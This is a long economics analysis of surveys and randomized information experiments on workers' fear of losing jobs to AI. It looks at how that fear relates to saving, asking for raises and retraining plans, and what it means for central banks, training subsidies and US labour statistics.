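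Expecting to lose a job soon would lower the amount a worker expects to save over the year, even if she saves more beforehand. Suppose a designer who usually saves $400 a month expects to be laid off at the end of March. She doubles her saving to $800 for three months and then lives on it. Over the year she puts aside $2,400 instead of her usual $4,800, so she would truthfully say she expects to save less, although she is preparing as hard as she can.

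A few workers like her could be enough to produce the whole gap, which is only 8 of every 100 people who worry about AI. This is plausible, since about 10 percent of workers in the sample that Karahan, Moore and Pilossoph studied thought they were more likely than not to lose their job within a year. The Boston Fed could test this explanation by excluding the worried workers who had told the New York Fed that they would probably lose their job, and checking whether the gap disappears.

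The survey's wording also makes it uncertain whether the result contradicts precautionary saving. Chapleau and colleagues define saving as income that people neither spend nor invest, so a worried bookkeeper who pays for a nursing course, or moves money from her savings account into shares, would count as saving less even though she is preparing for the future.

The other is that they report how many workers expected to save a smaller share but not how many expected to save a larger one. The invented figures below show why that matters.

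| | Expect to save less | Expect no change | Expect to save more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 workers worried about AI | 25 | 40 | 35 |
| 100 workers not worried | 17 | 68 | 15 |

Here the worried workers are 8 points more likely to expect to save less, as in the Boston Fed's results, but they are also 20 points more likely to expect to save more. Worry has split them, perhaps into those who have money to put aside and those who don't. The worried group as a whole will save more unless those who expect to save more plan much smaller changes than those who expect to save less.

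Among worried workers, Chapleau and colleagues found that men and people over 45 were especially likely to expect lower saving. The link between worry and lower expected saving was weaker among older workers who had used AI at work, but not among younger ones who had. They suggest that older workers who use AI may be better off or may worry less about finding another job. Several of these groups are small, so the patterns are better treated as questions for a larger survey than as findings.

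### Confidence and asking for a raise

Workers who feel that AI has made them more valuable may also be more likely to ask for a raise. According to Bracha and colleagues, 14 percent of workers who strongly agreed that they had become more productive since AI arrived said they were more likely to ask for one, compared with 3.1 percent of those who were neutral about their productivity. The estimates control for income, industry, age and education.

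Workers probably need both to feel secure in their jobs and to have something to bargain with before they will ask for more money. Those who strongly denied any gain from AI had about as little fear of losing their jobs as those who were sure of a gain, but they were much less likely to say they would ask.

The effect on pay across the economy must be small for now, because the workers surest of their gains are only 6 percent of those surveyed, and 14 percent of that group is less than 1 percent of the sample. The group is also so small that two or three different answers would move the 14 percent by several points.

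Workers who expected AI to raise their productivity may matter more to the saving results than to wages. They were also less likely to expect a lower saving rate, which Chapleau and colleagues link to hopes of faster pay growth. So part of the difference in expected saving between worried and confident workers may come from what they expect to earn rather than how much they want to save.

### From plans to actions

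All the survey results on AI concern workers' plans. Workers told the Boston Fed how much they expected to save and whether they were more likely to ask for a raise, but nobody checked what they did afterward. No published study appears to have matched workers' fear of AI with their later spending, job search or job changes.

Hartley and colleagues argue that fear of AI has economic consequences whether or not it is accurate, because workers who see a risk of layoff change their spending and job search. Their evidence comes from older research on job loss for any reason, including work by Hendren and by Karahan, Moore and Pilossoph. On job search, they cite the Austrian study of layoff risk, which found that unemployed people prefer safer employers. That finding doesn't show whether employed workers who fear AI start applying for other jobs.

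Worry about AI may change behaviour less than other worries about work do. A machinist who hears that his plant will close in June knows how long he has to prepare, while a worker who thinks AI might replace her at some point has no date and may not know what would help. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, similarly suggest that people's beliefs about inflation affect their spending only weakly because many households don't know how to act on them. For someone who fears AI, saving makes sense if she expects a few months out of work and retraining makes sense if she expects her occupation to shrink, but both have to come out of the same pay.

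The older evidence gives a rough upper limit on the effect. The Australian estimate is that spending falls by 4 percent when risk rises from 0 to 100 percent. If the 20 percent risk from AI that workers reported to Hartley and colleagues came entirely on top of the risks they already faced, that estimate would imply a spending cut of 0.8 percent. This is about half the fall in a typical American recession, which Karahan, Moore and Pilossoph put at 1.5 percent relative to trend. The true cut is probably much smaller, because the New York Fed's measure of workers' total risk is close to its long-run average, so AI can't have added anything like 20 points.

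A spending cut of 0.4 percent would be hard to detect in the New York Fed's panel, even though it covers both spending and job loss. If a typical household's spending swings by 20 percent from year to year, the average change among the 116 workers who worried about AI would have a margin of error of nearly 4 points, too large to detect even the 2.7 percent cut that Hendren found. The ECB's panel also follows the same people over time and is much larger. With 1,000 worried workers, the margin would be a little over 1 point, small enough to detect a cut of 2.7 percent but not one of 0.4 percent.

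## Experiments that change what workers expect

The Boston Fed found a link between worrying about AI and expecting to save less, but that doesn't show that the worry reduces expected saving. A shortage of money or general pessimism could cause both. Or people with little in the bank may find any threat to their job more frightening, in which case low saving causes the worry. Researchers can control for income, age and occupation, but not for things they haven't measured.

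An information experiment avoids this problem by creating a difference in beliefs unrelated to people's circumstances. Researchers survey a group of workers and show a randomly chosen half a fact or a forecast. People with short hours, little savings or a pessimistic temperament end up in both halves in roughly equal numbers. If the informed half then plans to save more than the other half, by a margin too large to be chance, researchers can attribute the difference to the information.

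Researchers can also estimate the effect of the belief itself. Suppose the informed workers rate their risk of losing their job 5 percentage points higher than the others do, and the share who plan to save more is 2 points higher. Dividing 2 by 5 gives an estimate that each extra point of perceived risk raises the share planning to save more by 0.4 points. This instrumental variable estimate is valid only if the information changed workers' plans solely by changing that belief. If the message also reminded workers about their pensions, the estimate would mix the effect of that reminder with the effect of perceived risk. The smaller the shift in belief, the more the division magnifies such an error.

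### Fear of automation and plans to retrain

The first experiments of this kind covered robots and automation as well as AI, and took place before ChatGPT was released. Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, surveyed 4,284 Americans aged 24 to 54 who were working or looking for work in early 2022. On average, respondents put the chance of losing their job to automation, robots or AI within ten years at 35 percent.

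Workers' fear of losing their job correlated strongly with their plans to respond. Golin and Rauh combined intentions to retrain, switch occupation and join a union into one index. On this index, workers who were certain of losing their job scored 0.87 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) above otherwise similar workers who saw no risk.

Half the sample then saw no information. The other half saw their own answer next to the average risk that people in their occupation had given in a 2020 survey. The average was bad news for about 55 percent of this second group, because it was higher than their own answer. For example, a cook who had answered 20 percent might learn that other cooks had answered 45 percent on average.

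The estimated change in the index of intentions was zero for a figure 100 points above the worker's own answer, with a 95 percent range from about −0.18 to +0.17. Joining a union was the one intention in the index that did change. Workers whose figure was at least 50 points above their own answer became 9.3 points more likely to say they would join one. Bad news also made people favour higher taxes and a larger basic income.

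The result suggests that fear doesn't make people retrain, but the information may have been too weak to change their fear. Golin and Rauh asked workers about the risk before showing them the figure, and don't describe asking again afterwards. If workers' beliefs moved only a tenth of the way towards the figure, the correlation would predict a rise of 0.09 in the employment index, too small for the experiment to detect. However, support for redistribution did shift, by about a quarter of what its correlation with fear would predict. A shift of the same proportion in the employment index would have been 0.22, which is outside the range. So the correlation probably exaggerates how much fear makes people plan to retrain or change jobs.

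A German experiment from the same spring did find an effect on training plans. Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023), in *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, told a random half of 3,012 employed people what share of the core tasks in their occupation existing technology could already do. The figures came from experts at the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. Two-thirds of respondents had underestimated that share. Among those in occupations where machines could do at least half the tasks, the median guess was 30 percent, while the median expert figure was 75 percent.

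The informed workers became more concerned about their professional future, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The control group put its chance of taking a course of at least 120 hours within two years at 40.7 percent on average, and the informed workers put theirs about 2.4 percentage points higher. Their estimated chance of retraining for a new occupation rose by about 3.4 points from 27.1 percent. Nearly all the increase came from people in highly automatable occupations.

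The results may differ because the Germans saw an expert assessment that was bad news for most of them, while the Americans saw other workers' guesses, which were bad news for some and good news for others. Germany's employment agency also subsidises long courses, so worried workers there have a way to retrain. But the German result has a weakness too. The message changed workers' stated plans, but when Lergetporer and colleagues offered further information on the spot about training programmes and ways to pay for them, informed workers asked for it no more often than the others.

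Innocenti and Golin's often-quoted 2022 study of 16 countries was a survey, not an experiment. Lergetporer and colleagues report that 30 percent of its respondents worried that machines or algorithms would replace them, and that the more fearful workers were more likely to plan training. Golin and Rauh found the same kind of correlation in their American sample, but changing the information respondents received didn't change their plans.

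Information can also calm people. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) found that most Americans and Germans saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment, while a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. Telling people about scientific findings on the likely effects of automation reduced these concerns. According to Lergetporer and colleagues, the message was that automation has had no net effect on total employment, and it did not change people's stated plans for their working lives.

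### Forecasts about AI

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people find AI more frightening when told it will arrive sooner. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. Each of these groups was given a different arrival date, either 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group read no forecast.

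UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the three forecasts together raised concern about job loss. Earlier dates generally didn't raise it more than later ones. None of the forecasts changed support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or public money for retraining.

According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the only individual forecast that raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount was the one for 2060. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the distant date more believable. The result may also be due to chance. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and the margin of error on a comparison between two of them was about 0.11 standard deviations. Two forecasts could therefore have had almost the same effect, with only one reaching statistical significance.

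The article also describes the rise in worry as slight, and people's views on when job losses would come hardly changed. Menon and Zhang call these beliefs "stubborn". Since each person answered only once, the study can't show whether the small effect lasted.

Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, asked the same people for their beliefs before and after the message, within a single survey. It ran in May and June 2024 among full-time employees in the United States and Japan who worked in sales and administration, engineering, planning and specialist roles, or creative jobs. The analysis covers 2,399 Americans and 1,726 Japanese. The median estimates were that generative AI would replace 10 percent of all jobs within one year, 20 percent within five and 30 percent within ten.

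One group then read that a well-known study put the share at 14 percent, and another group read that it was 47 percent. Since chance decided who saw which figure, comparing the groups shows what a 33-point difference in the message does to people's beliefs. On the paper's estimates, seeing 47 rather than 14 raised the average ten-year answer by about 2.3 points in the United States and 3.6 in Japan. For one year ahead, the effect was 1 point or less in both countries. (The paper's text describes a much larger response, of several points for each point of difference, but its own results table shows a few hundredths of a point, as does Indeed's summary.)

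In Japan, 75 percent of those who saw the higher figure said they were willing to use generative AI at work, compared with 70 percent of those who saw the lower one. In the United States, 63 percent of each group said they were willing.

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reports the Japanese result as a rise of 4.9 points in willingness for each extra point in the one-year forecast. The figure is large because the message moved that forecast by only about 1 point, and the estimate divides the 5-point gap in willingness between the groups by that change. Dividing the same gap by the 3.6-point change in the ten-year forecast gives about 1.4. Both figures assume that the message worked only by changing the forecast, but reading that AI could replace nearly half of all jobs might equally have made AI sound like a powerful tool worth trying.

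Aoki and colleagues suggest that Japanese workers had more room to take up AI, since only 31 percent used it privately, compared with 69 percent of Americans. Americans' willingness to use generative AI at work also had little room to rise, because 89 percent of those not already using it there were willing to.

Indeed has a commercial interest in the subject because it earns money from employers who advertise jobs. Its sister company, Indeed Recruit Partners, paid for the survey, and two of the four researchers have ties to one of the two companies. The other two worked at the central banks of Japan and South Korea. The small shifts in belief don't obviously serve Indeed, and the paper gives the estimates in full. Indeed's advice to employers, such as reassuring highly educated Americans that AI is meant to support their roles, warrants more caution because the experiment didn't test reassurance.

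### Why beliefs move so little

Workers do revise their beliefs substantially when the information is concrete. Lehner and colleagues, whose Austrian survey showed how little workers know about which firms are safe, also ran an experiment on layoff risk in November 2024. They told unemployed people the 2023 layoff rate at one type of employer, such as small firms, and asked them to guess the rate at another type, such as large firms. A random half then saw the correct answer. All participants estimated their own chance of being laid off within a year if they took a job at each type of firm.

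| Figure shown | Belief measured | Average shift for every 10 points of difference in the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs AI could replace (United States) | Share replaced within 1 year | 0.2 points |
| Same | Share replaced within 10 years | 0.7 points |
| Share of jobs AI could replace (Japan) | Share replaced within 1 year | 0.3 points |
| Same | Share replaced within 10 years | 1.1 points |
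| Last year's layoff rate at a type of firm (Austria) | Own chance of layoff at such a firm | 4.3 points |

The Austrian figure comes from people who passed the survey's checks on attention and understanding. Among all respondents, the figure was 3.4, still at least three times the largest shift in the AI experiment.

One explanation is how sure people already were. Someone who is unsure of her estimate should give new evidence more weight, and Aoki and colleagues found this pattern among Americans. For every 10 points of difference in the figure, respondents who weren't confident in their ten-year forecast changed that forecast by 1.5 points, while confident respondents changed theirs by 0.5. Engineers, high earners and people who used AI privately also changed theirs less. The Austrians, by contrast, had few prior beliefs to revise. Only 52 percent could correctly say whether their last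 employer's layoff rate had been above or below the median, about the same as if they had guessed.

A small shift can be rational. Suppose a designer thinks AI will replace 30 percent of jobs in ten years, give or take 10 points. If she moves 7 percent of the way towards a new estimate, as the average American did, she is treating that estimate as accurate only to within about 36 points either way. That is a defensible judgement about a forecast of what an unfinished technology will do to a whole economy.

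The average also combines people who changed their forecasts with people who didn't. In the ten-year forecasts, 46 percent of American respondents and 59 percent of Japanese respondents gave exactly the same answer before and after the message. Some may not have been paying attention, and others may have rounded their answers. If the designer's estimate rises from 30 to 31.2 percent, she will probably still type 30.

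People can also easily accept abstract messages without changing their own forecasts. The 14 and 47 percent figures came with no date, so a respondent could believe that AI will eventually replace 47 percent of jobs and still expect it to replace 20 percent within ten years. The figures also covered the whole economy. According to Golin and Rauh, Ladreit found in 2022 that economy-wide information changed people's view of the overall risk but not of the risk to their own occupation.

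Lergetporer and colleagues may have had more success because they told people about their own occupation. In 2025, Anelli and co-authors went further by showing workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their job, according to Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. The videos changed support for automation taxes and AI regulation but not for redistribution in general.

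The evidence that people distrust the source is weaker. Golin and Rauh told some workers that their figure came from expert economists at the University of Oxford and others that it reflected the opinions of people like them. Both groups saw the same figures, and their responses were the same within the margin of error. This suggests that the label matters little, but it does not show that people believed either one. Aoki and colleagues named no source, because trust in particular sources varies from person to person. Their respondents had good reason to doubt the figures, because the original studies estimated how many jobs were exposed to automation, and the survey changed "exposed" to "replaced". A follow-up question asking how reliable people found the figure would show whether doubt explains the small shifts.

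### Plans made minutes later

In most of these experiments, people read the message and are asked a few minutes later what they intend to do. The information is still fresh, and some respondents may give the answer they think the researchers want. A worker who has just read that software can do three-quarters of her job can easily guess what the survey is about when it asks her about training.

Lehner and colleagues reduced this problem by attaching a trade-off to some answers. Respondents could ask for tips on adapting their CV to large firms or to small firms, but not both, and they faced the same choice for a link to job adverts. When people came to see one type of firm as 10 points riskier, they were 9 to 10 points less likely to choose its CV tips and 6 to 7 points less likely to choose its adverts. They also planned to send those firms 0.6 fewer applications in the coming weeks, a fall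 of about a quarter.

The economists surveyed the same people again two weeks later. Among the 1,247 who answered both surveys, the effect of the information on beliefs had shrunk from 4.7 to 2.7 points for every 10 points of difference. A message with a smaller initial effect, such as the AI forecasts, might have no measurable effect after two weeks.

Stated plans can also fade, or may never have been firm. Battiston and colleagues showed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, or no statement. They then offered them a choice of real petitions on Change.org. About 43 percent said they intended to sign one, and around 3 percent did, or one in 14 of those who had said they would. If the same share of people followed through on plans to train, the 4.6-point rise in such plans that Lergetporer and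 colleagues found among Germans in highly automatable occupations would become a 0.3-point rise in actual training. People may think harder before saying they will take a course than before saying they will sign a petition, but a course also takes far more effort to complete.

Researchers can use official and commercial records to measure what people do, rather than relying on what they say they will do. In *Beliefs about Bots*, Eduard Brüll and two co-authors showed German tax advisers expert estimates of how much of their staff's work technology could do, including 100 percent for tax clerks. The advisers raised their own estimates but didn't change their plans to hire or dismiss people. The researchers then matched their answers to Germany's largest collection of job adverts and found no change in the vacancies they posted either. Here the plans matched behaviour fairly well, though a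 plan to carry on as before is the easiest kind to keep. The advisers also became more likely to plan training for their staff, which takes more effort to carry out.

No published experiment appears to have given workers information about AI and then tracked what they saved, which courses they took or where they applied for work. The likely effect on spending is too small for an ordinary survey to detect. On the Australian estimate, a message that raised workers' perceived risk of job loss by 4 points would cut their spending by only 0.16 percent, and even the ECB's panel of about 20,000 people is too small to pick up a change of that size.

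Training is a more realistic outcome to measure. If 5 percent of workers normally enrol on a long course within a year and the message raised that to 6 percent, about 16,000 people would be enough to detect the difference. A survey would struggle to recruit that many. Lehner and colleagues emailed almost 38,000 unemployed Austrians, and only 3,159 finished the questionnaire. But an employment service could put the message in the email itself, send it to a random half of the people registered with it, and count enrolments in its own records, so nobody would need to reply.

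## How policymakers use the answers

Central banks make the most use of workers' answers, partly because they run many of the surveys. Training agencies could use the answers to judge demand for AI courses, and governments could treat them as an early warning of layoffs. No trial has yet shown how fear of AI affects saving or training, so central banks have to set interest rates and legislators have to decide what to fund without that evidence.

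### Job worry and interest rates

A central bank has two reasons to watch how workers feel about their jobs. Worried households may spend less, which lowers demand and inflation and gives the bank a reason to cut interest rates. Workers who think AI has made them more valuable may ask for raises, which pushes up firms' costs and gives the bank a reason to keep rates higher.

The best-documented case of a central bank asking workers about a single threat to their jobs is the ECB's survey on US tariffs. In July 2025 it asked every employed member of its panel how the tariff announcements had affected their chance of losing their job. About 15 percent said the chance had risen, including 3 percent who said it had risen a lot. Consolo, Dias da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Tariffs*, say these answers matter because people who feel less secure are more likely to save and to cut back on spending.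 They could also check the answers against trade exposure. Worry was higher in countries where more jobs depend on exports to the US, such as Ireland (6.7 percent of jobs), than in countries where fewer do, such as Greece (just over 1 percent).

The ECB could ask the same question about AI. Workers would only have to say whether AI had raised their risk, which is easier than putting a percentage on it, although naming AI in the question would still make them think of it. The answers would be harder to check than those about tariffs. A tariff on car parts is bad news for the people who make them, but an exposure score wouldn't show whether software that drafts contracts would put a lawyer out of work or bring her more clients.

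Answers to the ECB's regular questions can also have conflicting implications for spending. Between January and April 2026, employed members of the panel became more afraid of losing their jobs, but unemployed members raised their estimate of their chance of finding one from 30.1 to 32.1 percent, according to Cyprus Mail. An official who looked only at fear of job loss would have expected weaker spending. But in Du and colleagues' simulations of US recessions, doubts about finding work drove almost all the extra saving.

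*AI's Impact on Labor and Hiring* (Athreya, 2026) is the fullest official account of AI anxiety in the United States. Kartik Athreya, the New York Fed's research director, contrasts workers' pessimism with firms' reports of fast adoption, very few layoffs due to AI and far more plans to retrain staff than to dismiss them. He concludes that the effects on labour and hiring have been "more muted" so far, although the anxiety remains.

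Much of his evidence was old when he published it in August 2026. The household survey he used to show workers' anxiety dates from February 2024, and the chart of firms' retraining plans from August 2024. His adoption figures are from August 2025, when 40 percent of service firms in the bank's region used AI and 44 percent expected to be using it within six months. By 2026 the share using it was above 60 percent. If firms misjudged their own adoption by that much, their 2024 retraining plans are a weak guide to what they will do now.

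"Muted" also describes total employment better than it describes employment among people starting out. A month after Athreya's post, the Census Bureau published *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), which found that new graduates in the most AI-exposed subjects saw their initial employment fall by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. In a November speech quoted in MacroBusiness' *Is the RBA worried about AI and jobs* (2026), Sarah Hunter, an assistant governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, saw little evidence of large effects on total employment but emerging signs of weaker hiring of young people in exposed occupations. The New York Fed's panel is poorly suited to detecting this pattern because it leaves out most graduates who still live with their parents.

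Firms' answers also depend on how far ahead they are looking. An ECB blog post in March 2026 found that companies that use AI heavily were more likely than others to hire soon, according to RTÉ's *AI may be creating instead of destroying jobs for now*. The article also cites an Ifo Institute study in which more than a quarter of German firms expected AI to lead to job cuts within five years. Both findings could be right, but a central bank setting interest rates for the next year or two has more use for the near-term one.

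### When lower rates would help

Even if workers' fears proved accurate, a central bank might not be able to do much about the job losses. Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, warned in February 2026 that ordinary monetary policy might not relieve unemployment caused by AI without adding to inflation, according to Curran's *Cook says Fed may not be able to counter AI-driven job loss* in Bloomberg. Suppose law firms replace half their paralegals with software and produce as much legal work as before. Lower interest rates would lead people to buy more houses and cars, but law firms still wouldn't need the paralegals. Prices would rise, and many of the paralegals would still be out of work.

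Fear of AI differs from replacement by AI because it reduces spending directly. If unemployment rises from 4 to 5 percent because frightened households have stopped eating out, cheaper borrowing can bring back some of the lost demand and some of the waiters' jobs. So a central bank facing a rise in unemployment would want to know how much of it came from fear and how much from replacement. A panel survey that records the same people's worries, spending and job losses could help answer that, which seems a better use for the AI questions than forecasting layoffs.

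For now, the AI risk that workers report probably has little effect on spending, cutting it by less than 1 percent even on generous assumptions. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) highlights other forces, including investment in data centres, spending by people whose wealth has grown, and AI-related price pressures. All of these push rates up. Worry about jobs would push them down, but the article's summary of the main forces does not include it.

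The evidence on pay is weaker still. Few workers say AI has made them more likely to ask for a raise. In a May 2026 speech republished by the BIS (the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks), Cook reported that the vast majority of small firms in a 2025 Federal Reserve survey said AI hadn't changed their labour costs. Raises also needn't cause inflation. If a designer earns 5 percent more and finishes 5 percent more designs, each design costs her employer the same in wages.

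### What workers say training is worth

In the Boston Fed's December 2024 module, 49 percent of workers said they could adjust to AI with proper training, and just under 29 percent said they could adjust on their own. Bracha and Tang argue that offering this training could ease the adjustment and bring workers' skills into line with firms' plans.

The 49 percent overstates how many workers need a course, because it includes some who would manage without one. At most 29 percent could adapt alone, so at least 20 percent must be confident only if they get training. Bracha and Tang put this group at about 10 percent, probably because they counted only workers who doubted they could manage alone, not those who were neutral. Their share was highest in health care and social assistance, at 15 percent. In the Philadelphia Fed's survey, workers in education and health were less likely than average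 to say AI was affecting their own jobs, so an agency that sent trainers where workers were most afraid could miss them.

A year later, the New York Fed's *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (2026) found that 38 percent of employed people called AI training important to them, while 15.9 percent had an employer that offered it. Those who valued training cited benefits to their work more often than fears about future jobs. Sixty-eight percent said it would make their job easier, 57 percent said it would make them more productive, and 39 percent thought most future jobs would involve AI.

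The New York Fed also tried to measure how much workers value AI training. It asked workers whose employer offered none what percentage of their salary they would give up for an otherwise identical job with extensive AI training. Workers who already had access were asked how much more pay they would need to accept an identical job without it.

| | Workers without access: pay they would give up | Workers with access: extra pay they would need |
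|---|---|---|
| Average | 11.4% | 24.2% |
| Median | 0% | 15% |
| Answered zero | 61% | 26% |
| Above zero, up to 10% | 20% | 21% |
| More than 10% | 19% | 53% |

The 11.4 percent average depends on some implausibly high answers. For every 100 workers without access, the answers add up to 1,140. The 61 who said zero contribute nothing, and the 20 in the next row, who offered up to 10 percent, contribute at most 200. The remaining 19 must therefore have offered an average of at least 49 percent of their salary. Hardly anyone would work for half pay to learn to use a chatbot. Random answers, which average 50, could account for much of the total. If everyone who offered more than 10 percent had offered exactly 10, the average would be between 2 and 4 percent.

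The 24.2 percent is also a poor measure of what training is worth to people who lack it. In their post, Hashim, Kosar and van der Klaauw suggest that loss aversion explains part of the gap, meaning that people demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. Selection may explain another part, since employers tend to offer AI training where the tools are most useful. An analyst who uses AI all day has good reason to want the training, but her answer is a poor guide to what it is worth to a bus driver. The group with access is also small, at only about 110 workers if the module reached about as many people as the Boston Fed's did a month later.

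A training subsidy should be based on the answers of workers who don't have access, and on the spread of those answers rather than their average. Most of these workers put the value at zero, so their answers would make a compulsory course for everyone hard to justify. A voluntary course could serve the 39 percent who would give up something. For a worker earning $50,000, an agency would value the course at $5,700 a year if it took the average at face value, and at about $1,500 if it capped the extreme answers.

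Some workers who report no demand for training may be mistaken. Nearly half of the workers who didn't consider training important said they didn't expect to use AI in their jobs. Adoption is rising so fast that many of them will probably turn out to be wrong. But stated demand doesn't show whether training helps, so an agency that overrides these workers' judgement needs other evidence, for example from offering places by lottery and comparing the later pay of winners and losers.

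Demand for training doesn't by itself show that the public should pay for it. If a bookkeeper values a $500 course at $2,500 a year, she has good reason to buy it herself. The case for a subsidy is stronger when she can't afford the $500, or when her employer won't pay because she might take her new skills elsewhere. Younger workers, people without a degree and people in their first year in a job said they would give up the largest share of pay for training, and those without a degree were also among the least likely to have access to it. A subsidy for them would be easier to defend than one for every worker. But a larger share of a small salary can be fewer dollars. For example, 10 percent of $30,000 is $3,000, while 5 percent of $80,000 is $4,000.

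### Acting on beliefs that may be wrong

Officials who want warning of job losses have a reason to look at workers' expectations, because official figures arrive late. In May 2026 the US government published employment by occupation for the year to May 2025. It counted about 10 million jobs in 18 occupations that it considers exposed to AI. Those jobs had fallen by 0.2 percent while total employment grew by 0.8 percent, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026), which left about 100,000 fewer jobs than if the occupations had kept pace. Beech notes that the records linking workers to employers appear four to six months late and don't include occupations. The New York Fed, by contrast, surveys its panel every month.

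Governments may also have reason to act on fears that turn out to be false. If a town's office workers all believe that AI will replace them within a year, its cafés lose customers whether or not the belief is true. Better unemployment benefits might persuade some of the workers to keep spending, since they would have less need to save. Correcting the belief would be cheaper, but in the experiments on AI forecasts, giving people information hardly changed their expectations.

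One objection to using these surveys is that workers' fears are a poor predictor of who will lose a job, or how many will. In the first quarter of 2026, soon after the Boston Fed found that worry about AI had doubled, Gallup asked people who were out of work after a layoff to describe the main reason for it in their own words. Only 1 percent named AI or automation (James and Pendell 2026, *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*). The share of employees who said their employer was cutting staff held steady at about 21 percent. James and Pendell warn that the 1 percent may understate AI's role, because workers who hear only that the firm is "restructuring" can't know what drove the decision. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, 90 percent of layoffs would have had some other main cause.

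Policymakers who rely on workers' fears may also help the wrong people first. In Hartley and colleagues' survey, workers who used generative AI in their jobs thought themselves more likely to lose them than non-users did. Gallup found that 62 percent of laid-off workers used AI at most once a year, compared with 50 percent of people in work, and the difference remained after it controlled for age, education, industry and time since the layoff. An employment service that helped the most worried workers first would therefore give priority to AI users, who so far seem to be the safer group. Gallup compared people at one moment and counted only laid-off workers who were still unemployed, so the difference may partly reflect AI users finding new jobs faster, which would also be a reason to help the others first.

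Overestimating job losses wastes more money when a state responds by training people in advance than when it raises unemployment benefits. Suppose a state has a million workers, who on average put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20 percent. The state prepares for 200,000 job losses, but only 20,000 people lose their jobs. If it has already bought 200,000 training places, it has wasted nine-tenths of the money, whereas if it has raised unemployment benefits, it pays the extra only to people who are out of work.

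Athreya makes a related argument for insurance. Most people sell one narrow skill, so a technology that suddenly makes it worthless can ruin a florist or an architect who would otherwise have welcomed cheaper goods. He adds that retraining, a stronger safety net and a universal basic income could each have unintended consequences. For example, higher benefits may lead some people to take longer to find work. Private insurers are unlikely to offer this protection, because workers know more than any insurer about their own risk, and those expecting a layoff would be the first to buy a policy. Hendren's paper on job loss argues that this is why a private market for unemployment insurance doesn't exist.

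Officials could also make better use of the advance notices of mass layoffs and plant closures that US law requires from larger employers. Beech points out that these notices go to state and local governments but not the federal government, and that they leave out smaller employers and remote workers. Collecting them nationally would give early warning of cuts that firms have decided on, which is better evidence than what their staff suspect.

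### What official surveys plan to ask

The ECB and the Federal Reserve Board already ask households what they expect AI to do to jobs. The 2026 American proposals to improve official labour statistics mostly cover how people use AI and what happens to them afterwards.

In a March letter, nine senators from both parties asked the Department of Labor, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and the Census Bureau to add AI questions to existing surveys (U.S. Senate, 2026). In June, three of the nine introduced the *AI DATA Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), and a member of the House introduced the *AWARE Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Both bills concern how people and firms use AI and the effects of that use, not what workers expect. At a U.S. Senate hearing in July, Jim Banks argued for another bill of this kind, saying that better data is a first step towards helping workers learn the skills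 they need.

| Proposal | What it would collect |
|---|---|
| Senators' letter | Questions on AI and work tasks in the monthly household survey; hires and layoffs related to AI from employers |
| AI DATA Act | Long-run surveys of the same people, employers' use of AI, and an annual report on its effects |
| AWARE Act | Statistics on AI use at work, starting within 18 months of the law passing |
| BLS time-use questions | Who uses AI, for which tasks, and how it relates to time spent on work and at home |

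None of these calls for questions about what workers expect. The time-use questions are the furthest along. The BLS plans to ask them for two years starting in January 2027, if the White House budget office approves them, according to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026).

The government's survey of displaced workers, which runs every other January, won't list AI as a reason for job loss through at least 2028 either. It counts people who lost a job because a workplace closed or moved, because there was too little work, or because the employer abolished their position, according to BLS's *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026). A filing on OMB.report shows that the 2026 and 2028 questionnaires are the same as the 2024 one. Adding AI to the list would only partly help, because the laid-off workers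 Gallup surveyed often gave reasons, such as restructuring, that could conceal AI's role.

One think tank proposal, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026), includes a draft question about expectations: "How do you think generative AI will affect your future job prospects?" The question would go into a new government panel of young people that starts in 2027 and into an annual supplement to the Current Population Survey. The youth panel is the more promising place, because the BLS follows its members for decades and could compare what they expected at 20 with what happened to them by 30.

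The draft wording needs work. In the youth panel, students could answer that AI will improve their prospects, worsen them or have no effect, but young people with jobs would have no "no effect" option, so those who expect no change would have to answer "don't know". In the ECB's 2024 survey, which offered "no effect", 37 percent of workers chose it. The supplement includes that option but puts the question only to people who use generative AI at work, which would leave out three in four workers by the Federal Reserve Board's count. This would probably make the workforce look more hopeful than it is, since users tend to be more optimistic about their careers. Neither version has a time frame or asks for a probability.

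Adding questions could also make people less likely to respond. The BLS told Congress in April 2026 that response rates for the Current Population Survey have fallen, and that the survey still samples 60,000 eligible households, as it did in 1981, although the population it covers has grown by 61 percent.

One well-chosen question might still be worth the burden. The Current Population Survey interviews the residents of each address for four months, stops for eight, and then interviews there for four more. In March it could ask workers for the percent chance that they will lose their job within a year, with a follow-up about AI's part in that risk, and then find out the next March what had happened to them. People who moved would drop out, including some who moved because they had lost a job. But if 20,000 workers answered both times and one in ten worried about AI, researchers could track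 about 2,000 worried workers, compared with about 70 in the Boston Fed's latest module.
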